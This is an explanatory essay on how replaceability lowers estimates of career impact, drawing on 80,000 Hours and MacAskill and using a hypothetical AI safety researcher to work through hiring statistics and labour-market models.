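# Replaceability of individual researchers in estimates of career impact

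## What does it mean for a researcher to be replaceable?

Replaceability, a concept in the study of career choice, is the extent to which other people would have produced the same value if a given person had not taken a job. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good, took up the idea in the early 2010s to estimate how much difference a career makes. Accounting for replaceability mainly lowers these estimates. Someone who wins a post ahead of a nearly equal rival may do a great deal of good in it but add little, because the rival would have done most of the same work.

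The usual illustration is a surgeon. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, used it in the nonprofit's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, and most of her patients would have lived anyway. Her contribution is the number who would have died under the other surgeon, which might be five or none, rather than all 100.

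The difference a person makes can even be negative. 80,000 Hours' early post *Just what is making a difference* gives an example from outside the labour market, in which someone saves an injured parent's life with first aid but leaves the parent with permanent spinal damage. Giving first aid would normally be the right thing to do, but it was a mistake if paramedics were standing by and would have done it properly.

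### A post in AI safety research

Technical AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from behaving dangerously. It ranges from experiments on current models to mathematical work on how future systems might behave. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, scientists and engineers do this work at AI companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in university groups, and at nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center. Government institutes also employ safety researchers. The field is young, and 80,000 Hours estimated that it had only about 300 people in 2022. The guide describes a strong need for skilled researchers but also says that jobs are very hard to get, partly because managers are in short supply. The surgeon's case carries over because the jobs are so hard to get. A laboratory that turns away good applicants seems to have someone else it could hire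 if its first choice declines.

Suppose Ana has an offer from such a laboratory. In the post she would produce 100 units of useful research a year. Ben, the next candidate on the list, would produce 90. The unit is arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. Five terms describe their situation:

- Direct impact is the value of the work a person does in a role, with no comparison to what would have happened otherwise. Ana's is 100.
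- Counterfactual impact is the value of the world in which the person takes the role minus the value of the world in which they do not.
- Replaceability is the extent to which others would have produced the same value had the person not taken the role. If Ben's 90 units are all that the world would get in place of Ana's 100, she is 90% replaceable.
- The runner-up is the candidate whom the employer would hire if the first choice declined, here Ben.
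- The single comparison is the estimate that subtracts only the runner-up's output in the same role. For Ana it gives 100 − 90 = 10.

Writers use the term "replaceability" in different ways. The topic page on the EA Forum, an online discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it. Taken literally, this definition means that someone with high replaceability is hard to replace, which is the opposite of the ordinary meaning.

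The single comparison is an estimate of counterfactual impact, and it can be wrong because it leaves out what Ana would do if she declined the job and what Ben would do if she accepted it. The 10 is also not Ana's share of the credit for the laboratory's results. That would be her Shapley share, which is calculated using a rule for dividing a joint product among its contributors.

Whether the discount matters depends on Ana's next-best option. She should still take the post, which adds 10 units, if her alternative would add 5, but not if it would add 20. Someone who looked only at the undiscounted 100 units would tell her to accept in both cases.

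### Where the argument came from

In *Against Common Sense*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2011) listed the replaceability of workers among four arguments for taking a lucrative job and giving the money away. Todd, one of the people who did most to popularise the replaceability argument, wrote a master's thesis on it the following year. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the single comparison the "Simple Analysis" and criticised it as incomplete, because each replacement sets off another further down the line. He also argued that the consequences of holding one job or another typically settle which career is ethically preferable.

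*The replaceability effect*, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2012, uses a simple version of the argument, which is easier to apply. The post considers whether it is acceptable for someone who plans to donate half of their pay to become an investment banker if banking does harm. It argues that banks have plenty of applicants, so the harm would mostly happen anyway, whereas the person who took the job instead would probably donate very little. (The post estimates that people in the top fifth of spenders typically donate about 0.4% of their spending.) It mentions that the other applicant would go elsewhere and set off a chain of job moves, but leaves this out of the argument on the ground that the effects are small in such a competitive profession.

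MacAskill (2013) gave the argument its academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, which appeared online in June 2013 and in print in 2014. The paper describes a graduate, Sophie, with two job offers. She can work as a charity doctor in the developing world for about $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career and donate two thirds of it, which leaves her the same $50,000 to live on. As a charity doctor she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, another applicant would take it and save perhaps nine, which means the difference she makes is one life a week. Her donations would be harder to replace, because whoever took the lucrative job instead would probably donate a very small part of the salary.

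MacAskill then put a number on the advantage of donating. Sophie's money might fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half of the benefit from her own charity work would have happened without her. Multiplying two, ten and two gives 40. Only the last factor of two comes from replaceability. If he had used the fraction from Sophie's own case, in which nine in ten lives would have been saved without her, that factor would have been ten and the total 200. Both fractions are illustrations rather than measurements, and the choice between them changes the result fivefold. In a footnote, MacAskill conceded that replacement can be considerably more complex than in the example, but he thought the basic philosophical point still held.

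The paper also defends some morally controversial careers in this way. If Sophie turned down a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else would do it, so her accepting the job seems unlikely to increase carbon dioxide emissions. A writer on the practical ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre objected to this use of the argument, and suggested that MacAskill's commitment to replaceability was probably why he did not count the harms of finance against a career in it.

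One student had planned to save lives by studying infectious diseases. On first reading about replaceability, the student decided that competing for a biomedical research post would be futile, because getting one would only displace applicants who were roughly as good. The student was deeply depressed for a time. In 2015, while working towards a doctorate in bioinformatics, the student still thought that researchers had already taken nearly every good idea. Another group had just published the analysis the student was attempting, using a far better method.

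### The 2015 retraction

In July 2015, Todd published a correction that kept the principle but gave it much less weight than 80,000 Hours had. Readers had been taking "less than it looks" to mean "next to nothing", and he described two ways they did this. Some excused taking a harmful job because someone else would do the harm if they didn't. Others dismissed a job offer from a high-impact nonprofit because they thought another applicant would take the job, so they would achieve little by doing it themselves. Ana would be making this second mistake if she heard that she was replaceable and never asked how much impact she would still have.

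His reply to both was partly arithmetical. Suppose that a person's "true" impact, his word for counterfactual impact, is 50% of what they appear to do directly. Half of a large good is still a large good, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. To ignore what remains, one would have to know that it is a small fraction, and Todd thought that people rarely know this, for three reasons:

1. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. In that case the person who declines is not replaceable at all.
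2. The person with the offer is the top candidate, so one should expect them to do the job better than whoever comes next. The difference could be significant, because organisations often report that they find it really hard to hire.
3. The candidate who loses out is free to work for another socially useful organisation, which sets off further effects that are hard to trace.

Each of these can bring true impact closer to direct impact. But Todd attached no numbers to them, and the second fits poorly with the 2012 banking post, whose author thought that the choice among top candidates was probably close to random and that they differed little in ability. Both may be right, since banks and small nonprofits recruit from very different pools. If so, the size of the discount in one profession is a poor guide to its size in another, and estimates for surgeons or bankers are of little use in estimating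 Ana's.

Todd also gave reasons to avoid harmful jobs whatever the size of the discount. Most moral theories outside consequentialism forbid harming someone even if that person would suffer the same harm anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman does. Harmful work can also damage the worker's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same.

He still thought that people who take a job that does direct good may have no true impact, or a negative one if they perform worse than the person they displaced, and that careers advice which looked only at direct impact was shallow at best. He also still thought replaceability supported earning to give, the strategy of taking a well-paid job to donate. Very few people give away 30% or more of their income, so those donations would very likely not have happened otherwise. But he now called this a relatively weak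 argument for earning to give, and put more weight on comparative advantage, the flexibility of money, good research into how to spend it, and the career capital (skills, connections and credentials) that high-earning jobs often bring.

Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view in its early days, in which people compare themselves only with whoever would otherwise have taken the job and conclude that their direct impact is near zero. It had also been slow to correct this misuse after learning of it. He feared that some people had been excessively discouraged from joining high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours, and he apologised on behalf of its staff. He recommended either researching the particular case, such as by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you, or focusing on more robust considerations: career capital, whether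 the organisation does high-impact work, and personal fit.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

Since then, 80,000 Hours has written little under the heading of replaceability. Its archive on the topic holds nine items, and the latest is a November 2020 podcast in which Todd explains how to analyse replaceability. A 2021 note on the retraction refers readers to that interview.

The argument still appears in the 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, which applies it to doctors. *Can one person make a difference?* argues that someone who enters medicine probably takes the place of another applicant to medical school. The number of students does not change, so the new doctor's effect comes mainly from being better at the job than the person who missed out. The guide combines this with other considerations and estimates that a doctor in the United Kingdom saves about three lives over a career.

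Readers easily confuse diminishing returns with replaceability. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* lowered the estimate from about 70 lives to about seven by considering what one extra doctor adds in a country that already has 300 for every 100,000 people. That reduction doesn't depend on whether someone else would have taken the job, so it would apply even to a doctor who displaced nobody.

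On AI, the advice is the opposite. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023; substantially updated in August 2024 and still online in September 2026) discusses the excuse that taking a slightly harmful job at an AI company makes no difference because so many people apply. 80,000 Hours considers this argument fairly weak, because a job offer is a reason to believe that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent. It adds that replaceability is "usually too hard to model to be considered as an important factor anyway". The reasoning about offers and talent applies equally to useful work. If the first choice is better and talent is scarce, Ana's 10 is probably too low.

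Todd's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In a May 2026 podcast interview that Qureshi (2026) conducted and summarised, he said that organisations cannot find enough people for operations, communications and policy, and that more technical researchers would also be welcome.

In an undated post, *replaceability v contextualized worthiness*, a coach to leaders in effective altruism blamed the idea of replaceability for much of the self-doubt and indecision among clients. The coach credited 80,000 Hours with trying to correct misunderstandings of the idea, but clients still tended to ask whether anyone in the world might do the job better. That is a much harsher test than comparing Ana with Ben, the person the laboratory would otherwise hire.

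### What the single comparison leaves open

Even when Ana compares herself with Ben, she has to guess how much more she would produce than he would. Her figure of 10 is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can change it a lot. It halves if Ben would produce 95 units and doubles if he would produce 80.

She also assumes that the laboratory would hire him. In a February 2026 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the host described two extremes: a job that stays empty because nobody else can do it, and a job market so liquid that a well-qualified successor takes the job at once. The single comparison fits only the second extreme. If the post stayed empty, the laboratory would lose all 100 units.

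When Ana takes the post, Ben does something else with his year. If he does useful research elsewhere, the world keeps part of what the single comparison treats as lost. Others may then change their plans in response to his. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) gives this as the reason that comparing two scenarios starts to break down in a community of thousands of people, each of whom adjusts to what the others do.

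## How much worse would the runner-up be?

Ana's lead of 10 units over Ben was an assumption. The lead she should expect depends on the number of applicants, how much they differ in ability, and how well the laboratory's selection process predicts their later work. Applicants tend to think only about the number, reasoning that if hundreds of people want a post, somebody else in the pool must be nearly as good as the first choice.

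In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), the author tested this reasoning by drawing imaginary applicants at random in a spreadsheet. When ability followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes human height, the reasoning held up. The gap between the best applicant and the next best shrank quickly as the pool grew, and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread. About two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the average.)

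With a lognormal distribution, in which a few people produce far more than everyone else, the result reversed and the gap widened as more people applied. A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and in this model the second effect was larger. A post could therefore be very competitive and its top candidate still hard to replace.

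The basic model assumes that the employer can tell which applicant is best. Real employers have to guess, and this changes the answer a good deal.

### From scores to output

Suppose 100 people apply to the laboratory, which scores them on interviews and tests, and the scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest score is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest is 2.15, a gap of 0.36. Ana has the highest score and Ben has the second highest.

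Scores predict performance imperfectly. If the correlation between them is 0.4 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction), a candidate who scores one standard deviation higher is expected to perform only 0.4 standard deviations better. Ana's expected lead in performance is 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

The difference in actual performance between two people with the same score has a standard deviation of about 1.3. Ana's lead is only about a ninth of this, so Ben is the better researcher about 46% of the time. Ana can infer from the offer that she is probably about one standard deviation above the average applicant, but she can infer very little about how she compares with Ben. Todd argued in 2015 that the person with the offer should expect to do the job better than whoever comes next. This is correct, but the expected advantage is small.

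The effect of a 0.14 standard deviation gap depends on how unequal output is. If output is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, Ana would produce only 2% or 3% more than Ben. If output is lognormal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, whose spread is called the log standard deviation. With a log standard deviation of 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median produces about 2.7 times as much as the median researcher. Ana's expected output is then e^0.144, or about 1.15, times Ben's. If she would produce 100 units, he would produce about 87.

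In the lognormal case, the first choice produces e^(r × s × g) times as much as the runner-up, where r is the correlation between scores and performance, s is the log standard deviation of output and g is the gap between their scores. The table uses the average gap for each pool size and sets s to 1. The last three columns give the first choice's lead in output.

| Applicants | Average gap in scores | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Perfect selection |
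|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 31% | 49% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 15% | 24% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 12% | 19% | 33% |

Even with five applicants and a correlation of 0.4, the runner-up is the better researcher about 42% of the time.

*Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discusses much larger gaps. Todd said that organisations in effective altruism sometimes see big differences even among their top few candidates, and that it wouldn't be crazy for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one. A twofold lead is hard to believe as an average across hiring rounds. With 100 applicants, it would require a log standard deviation of about 1.9 even if selection were perfect, and nearly 5 at a correlation of 0.4. With a log standard deviation that high, a researcher one standard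 deviation above the median would produce more than 100 times as much as the median researcher.

Individual hiring rounds can differ a lot from the average, though. If Ana's score were one standard deviation above Ben's, she could expect to produce 49% more than he would, even at a correlation of 0.4. The laboratory knows the scores, so she has good reason to ask about them. But an employer that assumes a large gap in scores means an equally large gap in performance will overestimate what it loses if she declines.

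The first choice's lead shrinks as more people apply in the table but grows in 80,000 Hours' lognormal result, because the table gives the lead as a percentage and the spreadsheet measured the absolute gap in output. With perfect selection, going from 10 applicants to 100 cuts the lead from 71% to 43%. But both finalists are much better in the larger pool, so the absolute gap roughly doubles, from about 1.9 times the median applicant's output to about 3.7 times.

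This growth disappears when selection is as poor as the example assumes. 80,000 Hours found that the absolute gap stays constant, whatever the number of applicants, if the log standard deviation is 0.4. The true log standard deviation in the example is 1, but with a correlation of 0.4, the part of the spread an employer can predict has a log standard deviation of only 0.4. More applicants would still give the laboratory a better first choice, but would not increase what it lost by hiring the runner-up instead. 80,000 Hours also added errors of assessment to its model, which reduced the gaps. But those errors typically multiplied a person's true productivity by between 0.4 and 2.2, so they were mild compared with the errors in the example.

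The calculation changes again when an employer fills several posts at once. One organisation that was trying to hire ten people told 80,000 Hours that it had many similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. In the lognormal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. However, the eleventh applicant is the runner-up for all ten posts. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 and a log standard deviation of 1, Ana would expect to produce about two thirds more than this person if she had the highest of 100 scores, but only about 2% more if she had the tenth highest.

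### How well employers can predict performance

The correlation of 0.4 is close to the best that psychologists have found for a single selection method. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared these estimates with those of an influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. The last column below applies the new estimates to a pool of 100 with a log standard deviation of 1.

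| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | First choice's lead in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 16% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 15% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 12% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 7% |

The old figures were too high mainly because of a statistical correction. When employers use a test to choose whom to hire, the people hired have more similar scores than the applicants as a whole. This makes the test look somewhat less predictive than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. The adjustment makes sense for studies that follow applicants into the job. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, who had almost never been chosen by that test alone. The range of their scores had usually narrowed very little, so the large adjustment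 inflated the result.

Employers can do somewhat better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of up to five common methods and found an average correlation of 0.47, which would raise Ana's lead to 18%. The correlations also vary a lot between workplaces. For structured interviews, about one workplace in ten would have a correlation below 0.18.

These are averages over many occupations, and an AI laboratory may do better or worse. It might do better by watching people work. 80,000 Hours gives candidates a trial of several days before hiring them, and Todd recalled that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy once tried out 12 researchers for three to six months. A trial that long presumably reveals much more than an interview. If it raised the correlation to 0.6, the first choice's lead would be 24%.

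The size of the pool matters less than applicants tend to think. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a job seeker who had applied for about 25 roles in effective altruism reported that each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200. Many of them may not have been serious rivals. UCLA Anderson Review described a model of recruitment in which unqualified people rejected by one employer move on to the next, so the same weak candidates turn up in many pools. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants were serious rivals, Ana's lead would be about 15% rather than 12%. The change is large only when very few people can do the work.

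### How unequal is research output?

The log standard deviation is the least certain number in the calculation. 80,000 Hours suspected that top performers differ a great deal in difficult and creative work such as academic research, but also mentioned evidence that output follows a normal distribution even in complex jobs such as medicine. Todd reported that many of the biomedical researchers 80,000 Hours interviewed thought the best researchers often produce far more than others. He added that one researcher might write several times as many papers as another on the same pay.

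Citations are even more unequal. Most aspiring academics have few, while some have tens of thousands. But 80,000 Hours warned that citation counts probably exaggerate differences in productivity. A well-known author attracts readers, and a widely cited paper is easier to find and cite again. Output also depends on a researcher's colleagues, equipment and employer, and Ben would have the same ones as Ana if he took the post. If half of the variance in log output came from advantages like these, the log standard deviation due to the researchers themselves would be about 0.7 instead of 1. Ana's lead would fall to 11%, or almost exactly 100 units against 90.

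Applicants also vary less than researchers in general, because people who would be bad at the job mostly don't apply and the most accomplished look for something more senior. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, Ana's lead would be only 7%. But if a few safety results are worth vastly more than the rest, papers and citations may understate how much researchers differ. With a log standard deviation of 2, her lead would be 33%.

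All these figures also assume that selection methods predict the logarithm of research output as well as they predict overall job performance, which is what Sackett and colleagues estimated. If employers are especially good or bad at spotting the rare researcher who produces far more than others, the true lead could be quite different.

### What happens when a firm loses a worker

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied replacement in German firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees where a worker had died unexpectedly. They used social security records to find about 34,000 full-time workers who died before 65 and had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each worker's firm to a similar firm where nobody had died, and compared how the two changed over time.

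After a worker died, the remaining staff's earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for all the remaining workers came to about €4,200, or 13% of what the average deceased worker had earned in a year. The firms made only 0.40 additional hires per death in the first year, then 0.23 and 0.08 in the next two. If a firm could easily hire an equally good outsider, a death should not affect what it pays the remaining staff. These results therefore suggest that the firms found their existing staff more valuable because outsiders could not fully replace the person who had died.

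The gains were larger for colleagues in the same occupation. When a manager or a worker in a highly skilled or specialised occupation died, colleagues in other occupations tended to lose pay instead, as one would expect if they had depended on that person's work. The estimates for managers are imprecise because few of those who died were managers.

Jäger and colleagues used an economic model to estimate from these effects that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. In surveys, employers usually put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The model's estimate is higher partly because it includes delays and the loss of an experienced worker's knowledge of the firm. Estimated replacement costs were about twice as high in thin labour markets, where few local workers have the relevant skills, although the underlying differences in pay were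 not statistically significant. The firms did not seem to replace people more easily where unemployment was high. This may be because a good match is harder to find when there are more applicants and they are less suitable.

AI safety is a thin labour market too, so replacing an established researcher there could well be expensive. But these firms were mostly in manufacturing and services, and the typical worker had done an apprenticeship, so deaths of eminent scientists are better evidence about senior researchers. More importantly, the workers who died had been with their firms for about nine years on average, while Ana has not started yet. The laboratory would have to train its new researcher whether it hired her or Ben, so most of this cost does not affect the gap between them on their first day. The study is more relevant to how much the laboratory would lose if Ana left after several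 years.

### When the replacement has different aims

Ben might be as able as Ana and still do less for safety, because he would choose different questions. In the 2020 conversation, Koehler and colleagues discussed why a company such as DeepMind couldn't simply spend money to staff its safety teams. Todd answered that someone who really cares about making AI safe can pick much more effective topics than someone who is just intellectually interested in the area. Money can't quickly make people care, but it can attract those who were already close to switching and pay for fellowships, which usually take time to work.

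Differences in aims can easily matter more than differences in skill. Suppose Ben would produce 90 units of research a year if he spent all his time on important safety questions, but he would spend half of it on questions that make little difference. His useful output is then 45 units, and Ana's lead rises from 10 to 55. None of the hiring calculations for a pool of 100 gave a lead nearly as large.

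Aims matter most at a company that also builds frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time. A researcher there can drift towards work that mainly makes the company's products more capable. If that half of Ben's time did 20 units of harm by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, his net contribution would be 25 and Ana's lead would be 75. Someone who thinks faster progress is harmless would not subtract the 20. A researcher who cares less about safety might also be slower to object when the company wants to release a risky model.

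Ana's lead also depends on how much freedom she has. Todd said that journalists who want to do good can steer some of their work towards important subjects but don't fully control what they write about. A junior researcher whose manager has already chosen the project also has limited control, so Ana and Ben would do much the same work in that role, whatever their motives. Her aims would matter more if she led a team or set its research agenda.

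*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* covers the opposite case. The author, who works in policy, is writing about charities and public service with uncontroversial goals, where the next-best candidate probably has similar values and skills. The post excludes earning to give and party politics, where other candidates' values may be very different. A small nonprofit that does only safety research may be more like these charities, especially if it asks applicants why they want to work on the problem. If Ben shares Ana's aims, any difference between them has to come from skill, knowledge or ideas.

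Even then, Ben might not do the same work. The post's example is a civil servant on a pandemic strategy who suggests covering laboratory leaks and bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks. Colleagues with the same values might all agree, but none had thought of it. Small differences in skill can also matter a lot. Over a year, a slightly better fundraiser might raise $1 million where another would raise $800,000, but a single donor with $1 million to give might give it all to one and nothing to the other. Some research is similar, since a proof with a serious gap may be worth very little. But employers can be poor at ranking finalists, so Ben, rather than Ana, might be the one who would have closed the gap.

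## Would the role be filled at all?

The example so far has assumed that Ben takes the post if Ana declines it. But the laboratory might leave the post empty without her, or it might have been willing to hire them both. Economists ask how many more people work in an occupation when one more person becomes willing to work in it. If the answer is one, the newcomer displaces nobody, and if it is zero, each newcomer who gets a job displaces someone else.

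### One more willing worker

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) answers this question with the textbook model of supply and demand. The post uses words and diagrams, but a short derivation gives a numerical answer when both curves are straight lines.

Let w be the wage. Employers want to fill A − bw posts, so b is the number of posts they add when the wage falls by one unit. C + dw people want the work, so d is the number who leave when the wage falls by one unit. The wage settles where the two are equal:

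A − bw = C + dw, so w = (A − C)/(b + d)

One more willing worker raises C by 1, which lowers the wage by 1/(b + d). Employers add b posts for each unit of that fall, so the number of people employed rises by:

b/(b + d)

The lower wage also leads other workers to leave, at a rate of d/(b + d) of a worker per newcomer. Suppose that for every $1,000 fall in annual pay, employers add three posts and one worker leaves. A newcomer then lowers annual pay by $250, employers add 0.75 of a post, and 0.25 of a worker leaves.

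The fraction is an average. If 1,000 newcomers would lead to 750 more jobs, each accounts for 0.75 of a job on average. Most of them change nothing, because most employers would never notice one extra applicant, but a few happen to push an employer into expanding.

The table shows how the result varies, with 80,000 Hours' examples.

| Labour market | Increase in people employed | Example |
|---|---|---|
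| The number of posts is fixed (b = 0) | 0 | Training places for doctors and barristers in the UK |
| Workers move easily to other fields (d is larger than b) | Less than 0.5 | Banking and consultancy |
| Both sides respond equally (b = d) | 0.5 | Qualified doctors |
| Workers strongly prefer the field (b is larger than d) | 0.5 to 1 | Charities |
| The employer hires everyone suitable | Close to 1 | GiveWell, a charity evaluator that found it hard to recruit |

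In AI safety, as in the charity sector, people who care about the problem are unlikely to leave over a small pay cut, so d should be small. But 80,000 Hours also suspected that b is small in knowledge-based work, because employers can't easily replace researchers with equipment when their pay rises. Only the ratio of b to d affects the result, so knowing that both are small does not help to estimate it.

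Measurements from other occupations don't settle it either. Economists usually report elasticities, which give the percentage change in the number of workers when pay changes by 1%, and these can replace b and d in the formula. If safety nonprofits spend a fixed total on salaries, a 1% fall in pay lets them employ 1% more people, so their elasticity of demand is 1. For supply, 80,000 Hours cited one study of nurses that put the elasticity facing an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, and if the supply of safety researchers were like that of these nurses, a newcomer would add between 0.21 and 0.91 of a worker. In a comment on a blog post, Todd gave an almost equally wide range for ordinary job markets, 0.2 to 0.8.

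The model also assumes many competing employers, whereas AI safety has few. If the supply and demand curves are straight lines, a newcomer adds less where one employer dominates. The increase is b/(2b + d), which is a third rather than a half when b and d are equal. A dominant employer limits hiring to keep pay down, and it takes part of the benefit of an extra worker by lowering everyone's pay. 80,000 Hours thought that a newcomer would add slightly more in this case.

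### When pay does not adjust

In this model, a newcomer creates work for others only by lowering pay, and pay cannot always fall. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the garment industry in Asia, where the legal minimum wage is above the level at which everyone who wanted a job would find one. An extra garment worker there has to wait for a job, and total employment stays the same. A laboratory is in a similar position if it sets a salary before advertising and doesn't cut it when many people apply.

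The number of people employed is then the number of posts or the number of suitable people, whichever is smaller. Suppose the laboratory has ten posts. If seven other people meet its standard, hiring Ana raises the staff from seven to eight. If twelve others do, the staff stays at ten and she displaces one of them. She adds either one worker or none, and an estimate between zero and one expresses her uncertainty about which.

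Some employers use threshold hiring, which means they hire everyone who meets a standard instead of filling a set number of posts. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hired as many qualified people as it could find. If Ana's laboratory worked this way, it would hire Ben if he met the standard, whether or not Ana took a job there. Her full 100 units would then depend on her decision, because Ben would not be replacing her.

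Threshold hiring looks irrational, since a firm that is short of people could presumably offer more money or spend more on recruitment. Kuhn replied that technical talent may be so scarce that higher pay would attract few extra people, and that firms with high profit margins can survive mistakes. In any case, someone choosing a job should go by how the firm hires, whether or not that is rational. 80,000 Hours accepted that the market model fails for highly specialised jobs such as those at GiveWell and Jane Street. It expected such cases to be rare at entry level and more common as people gain specialised skills.

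A commenter on Kuhn's post, who signed as Paul, pointed out that a firm's hiring standard can change even if it looks fixed from the inside. A firm may hire anyone who would earn it more than they cost, but a new trader earns less as finance gets more crowded. As more people enter, firms raise their standards, and someone else is later turned away, perhaps by a different firm. Paul therefore expected the long-run increase in traders from one more entrant to be much closer to the supply-and-demand result than to one.

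Standards have risen in at least one AI safety programme. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and its participants' technical ability rose over the same period. This fits Paul's argument. However, another programme, Pivotal, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and one rough guess is that acceptance rates across such programmes have held steady for about two years because the number of places has grown with interest. If that is right, the standard for the last person admitted may have changed little, and newcomers have mostly added to the total.

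### The chance of an empty post

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ana's post would stay empty for the year if she declined, and a 70% chance that the laboratory would hire Ben. Her impact in the post is then:

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37

This is nearly four times the 10 units found by comparing her with Ben alone. Ben would have to produce 63 units instead of 90 for a difference in ability alone to have the same effect. If the chance of an empty post is p, her impact is 10 + 90p, so each ten-percentage-point increase in that chance adds 9 units.

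The 30% is an assumption, but not an implausible one. The German firms that Jäger and colleagues studied made about 0.7 additional hires per death over three years. Some of the shortfall from one hire per death arose because existing staff were more likely to stay, so it doesn't mean that three posts in ten remained empty. Small German firms are also a poor guide to an AI laboratory. Ana would learn more by asking the laboratory, as Todd advised.

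The laboratory is most likely to leave the post empty if Ben looks weak, so the 90 units should be what he would produce in the cases where the laboratory hires him. If Ana lowers that figure because he might be unsuitable, and also adds a 30% chance that the laboratory rejects him as unsuitable, she counts the same risk twice and exaggerates her impact.

The length of the vacancy also matters. If the laboratory rejected Ben and took six months to find someone as productive as him, it would get 45 units in the first year instead of none. Ana's impact that year would then be 55 rather than 100. If there were a 30% chance of this happening, her expected impact for the year would be 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 10 = 23.5. From the second year on, her impact would fall back to 10. The laboratory may also recover part of the loss by spending the unused salary on something else.

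### Applicants and vacancies in 2026

In 2026, AI safety organisations attracted many applicants but still struggled to fill some roles. A review of hiring in the field, compiled in late April, drew on about three years of published posts and documents. Many of the research fellowships through which newcomers usually enter the field accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. The reviewer still expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026, a high number for a young, small field. Yet many fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for. Vacancies for generalists, who do work such as operations, often attracted hundreds of applicants, but by most accounts almost none met the employer's expectations.

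The review has clear limits. The acceptance rates came from the reviewer's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Much of the other material came from a few organisations that publish a lot, and there was almost nothing recent on employers in AI governance. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months.

Low acceptance rates also make places look scarcer than they are, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have about a 26% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. The true figure is probably lower because programmes select for similar qualities, but 3% still underestimates a serious applicant's chances of getting a place somewhere.

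A separate set of 25 interviews covered 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, or had recently done so, and seven leaders and recruiters in the field. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. Interviewees also described vacancies that stayed open for months and employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

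Most of the candidates came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, and people who keep getting rejected have reason to think employers are too cautious. The candidates had backgrounds in fields such as operations, policy, law and technology, so their experience may be a poor guide to research posts. The interviews also don't show how many vacancies employers eventually filled.

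Employers emphasise the quality of candidates. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which covered technical research, policy and communications, reported that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, described a larger survey, conducted with Todd, that asked people running AI safety organisations whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find. These answers show what employers consider scarce, but to estimate p, Ana would need to know how often employers hire the runner-up after their first choice declines.

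### Too few suitable people, or too few places?

A post may stay open despite hundreds of applicants because few of them meet the standard, and anyone who does is then hard to replace. It may also stay open because the employer has room for very few people or is slow to choose, even though many applicants meet the standard. In that case, one more good applicant mainly displaces another.

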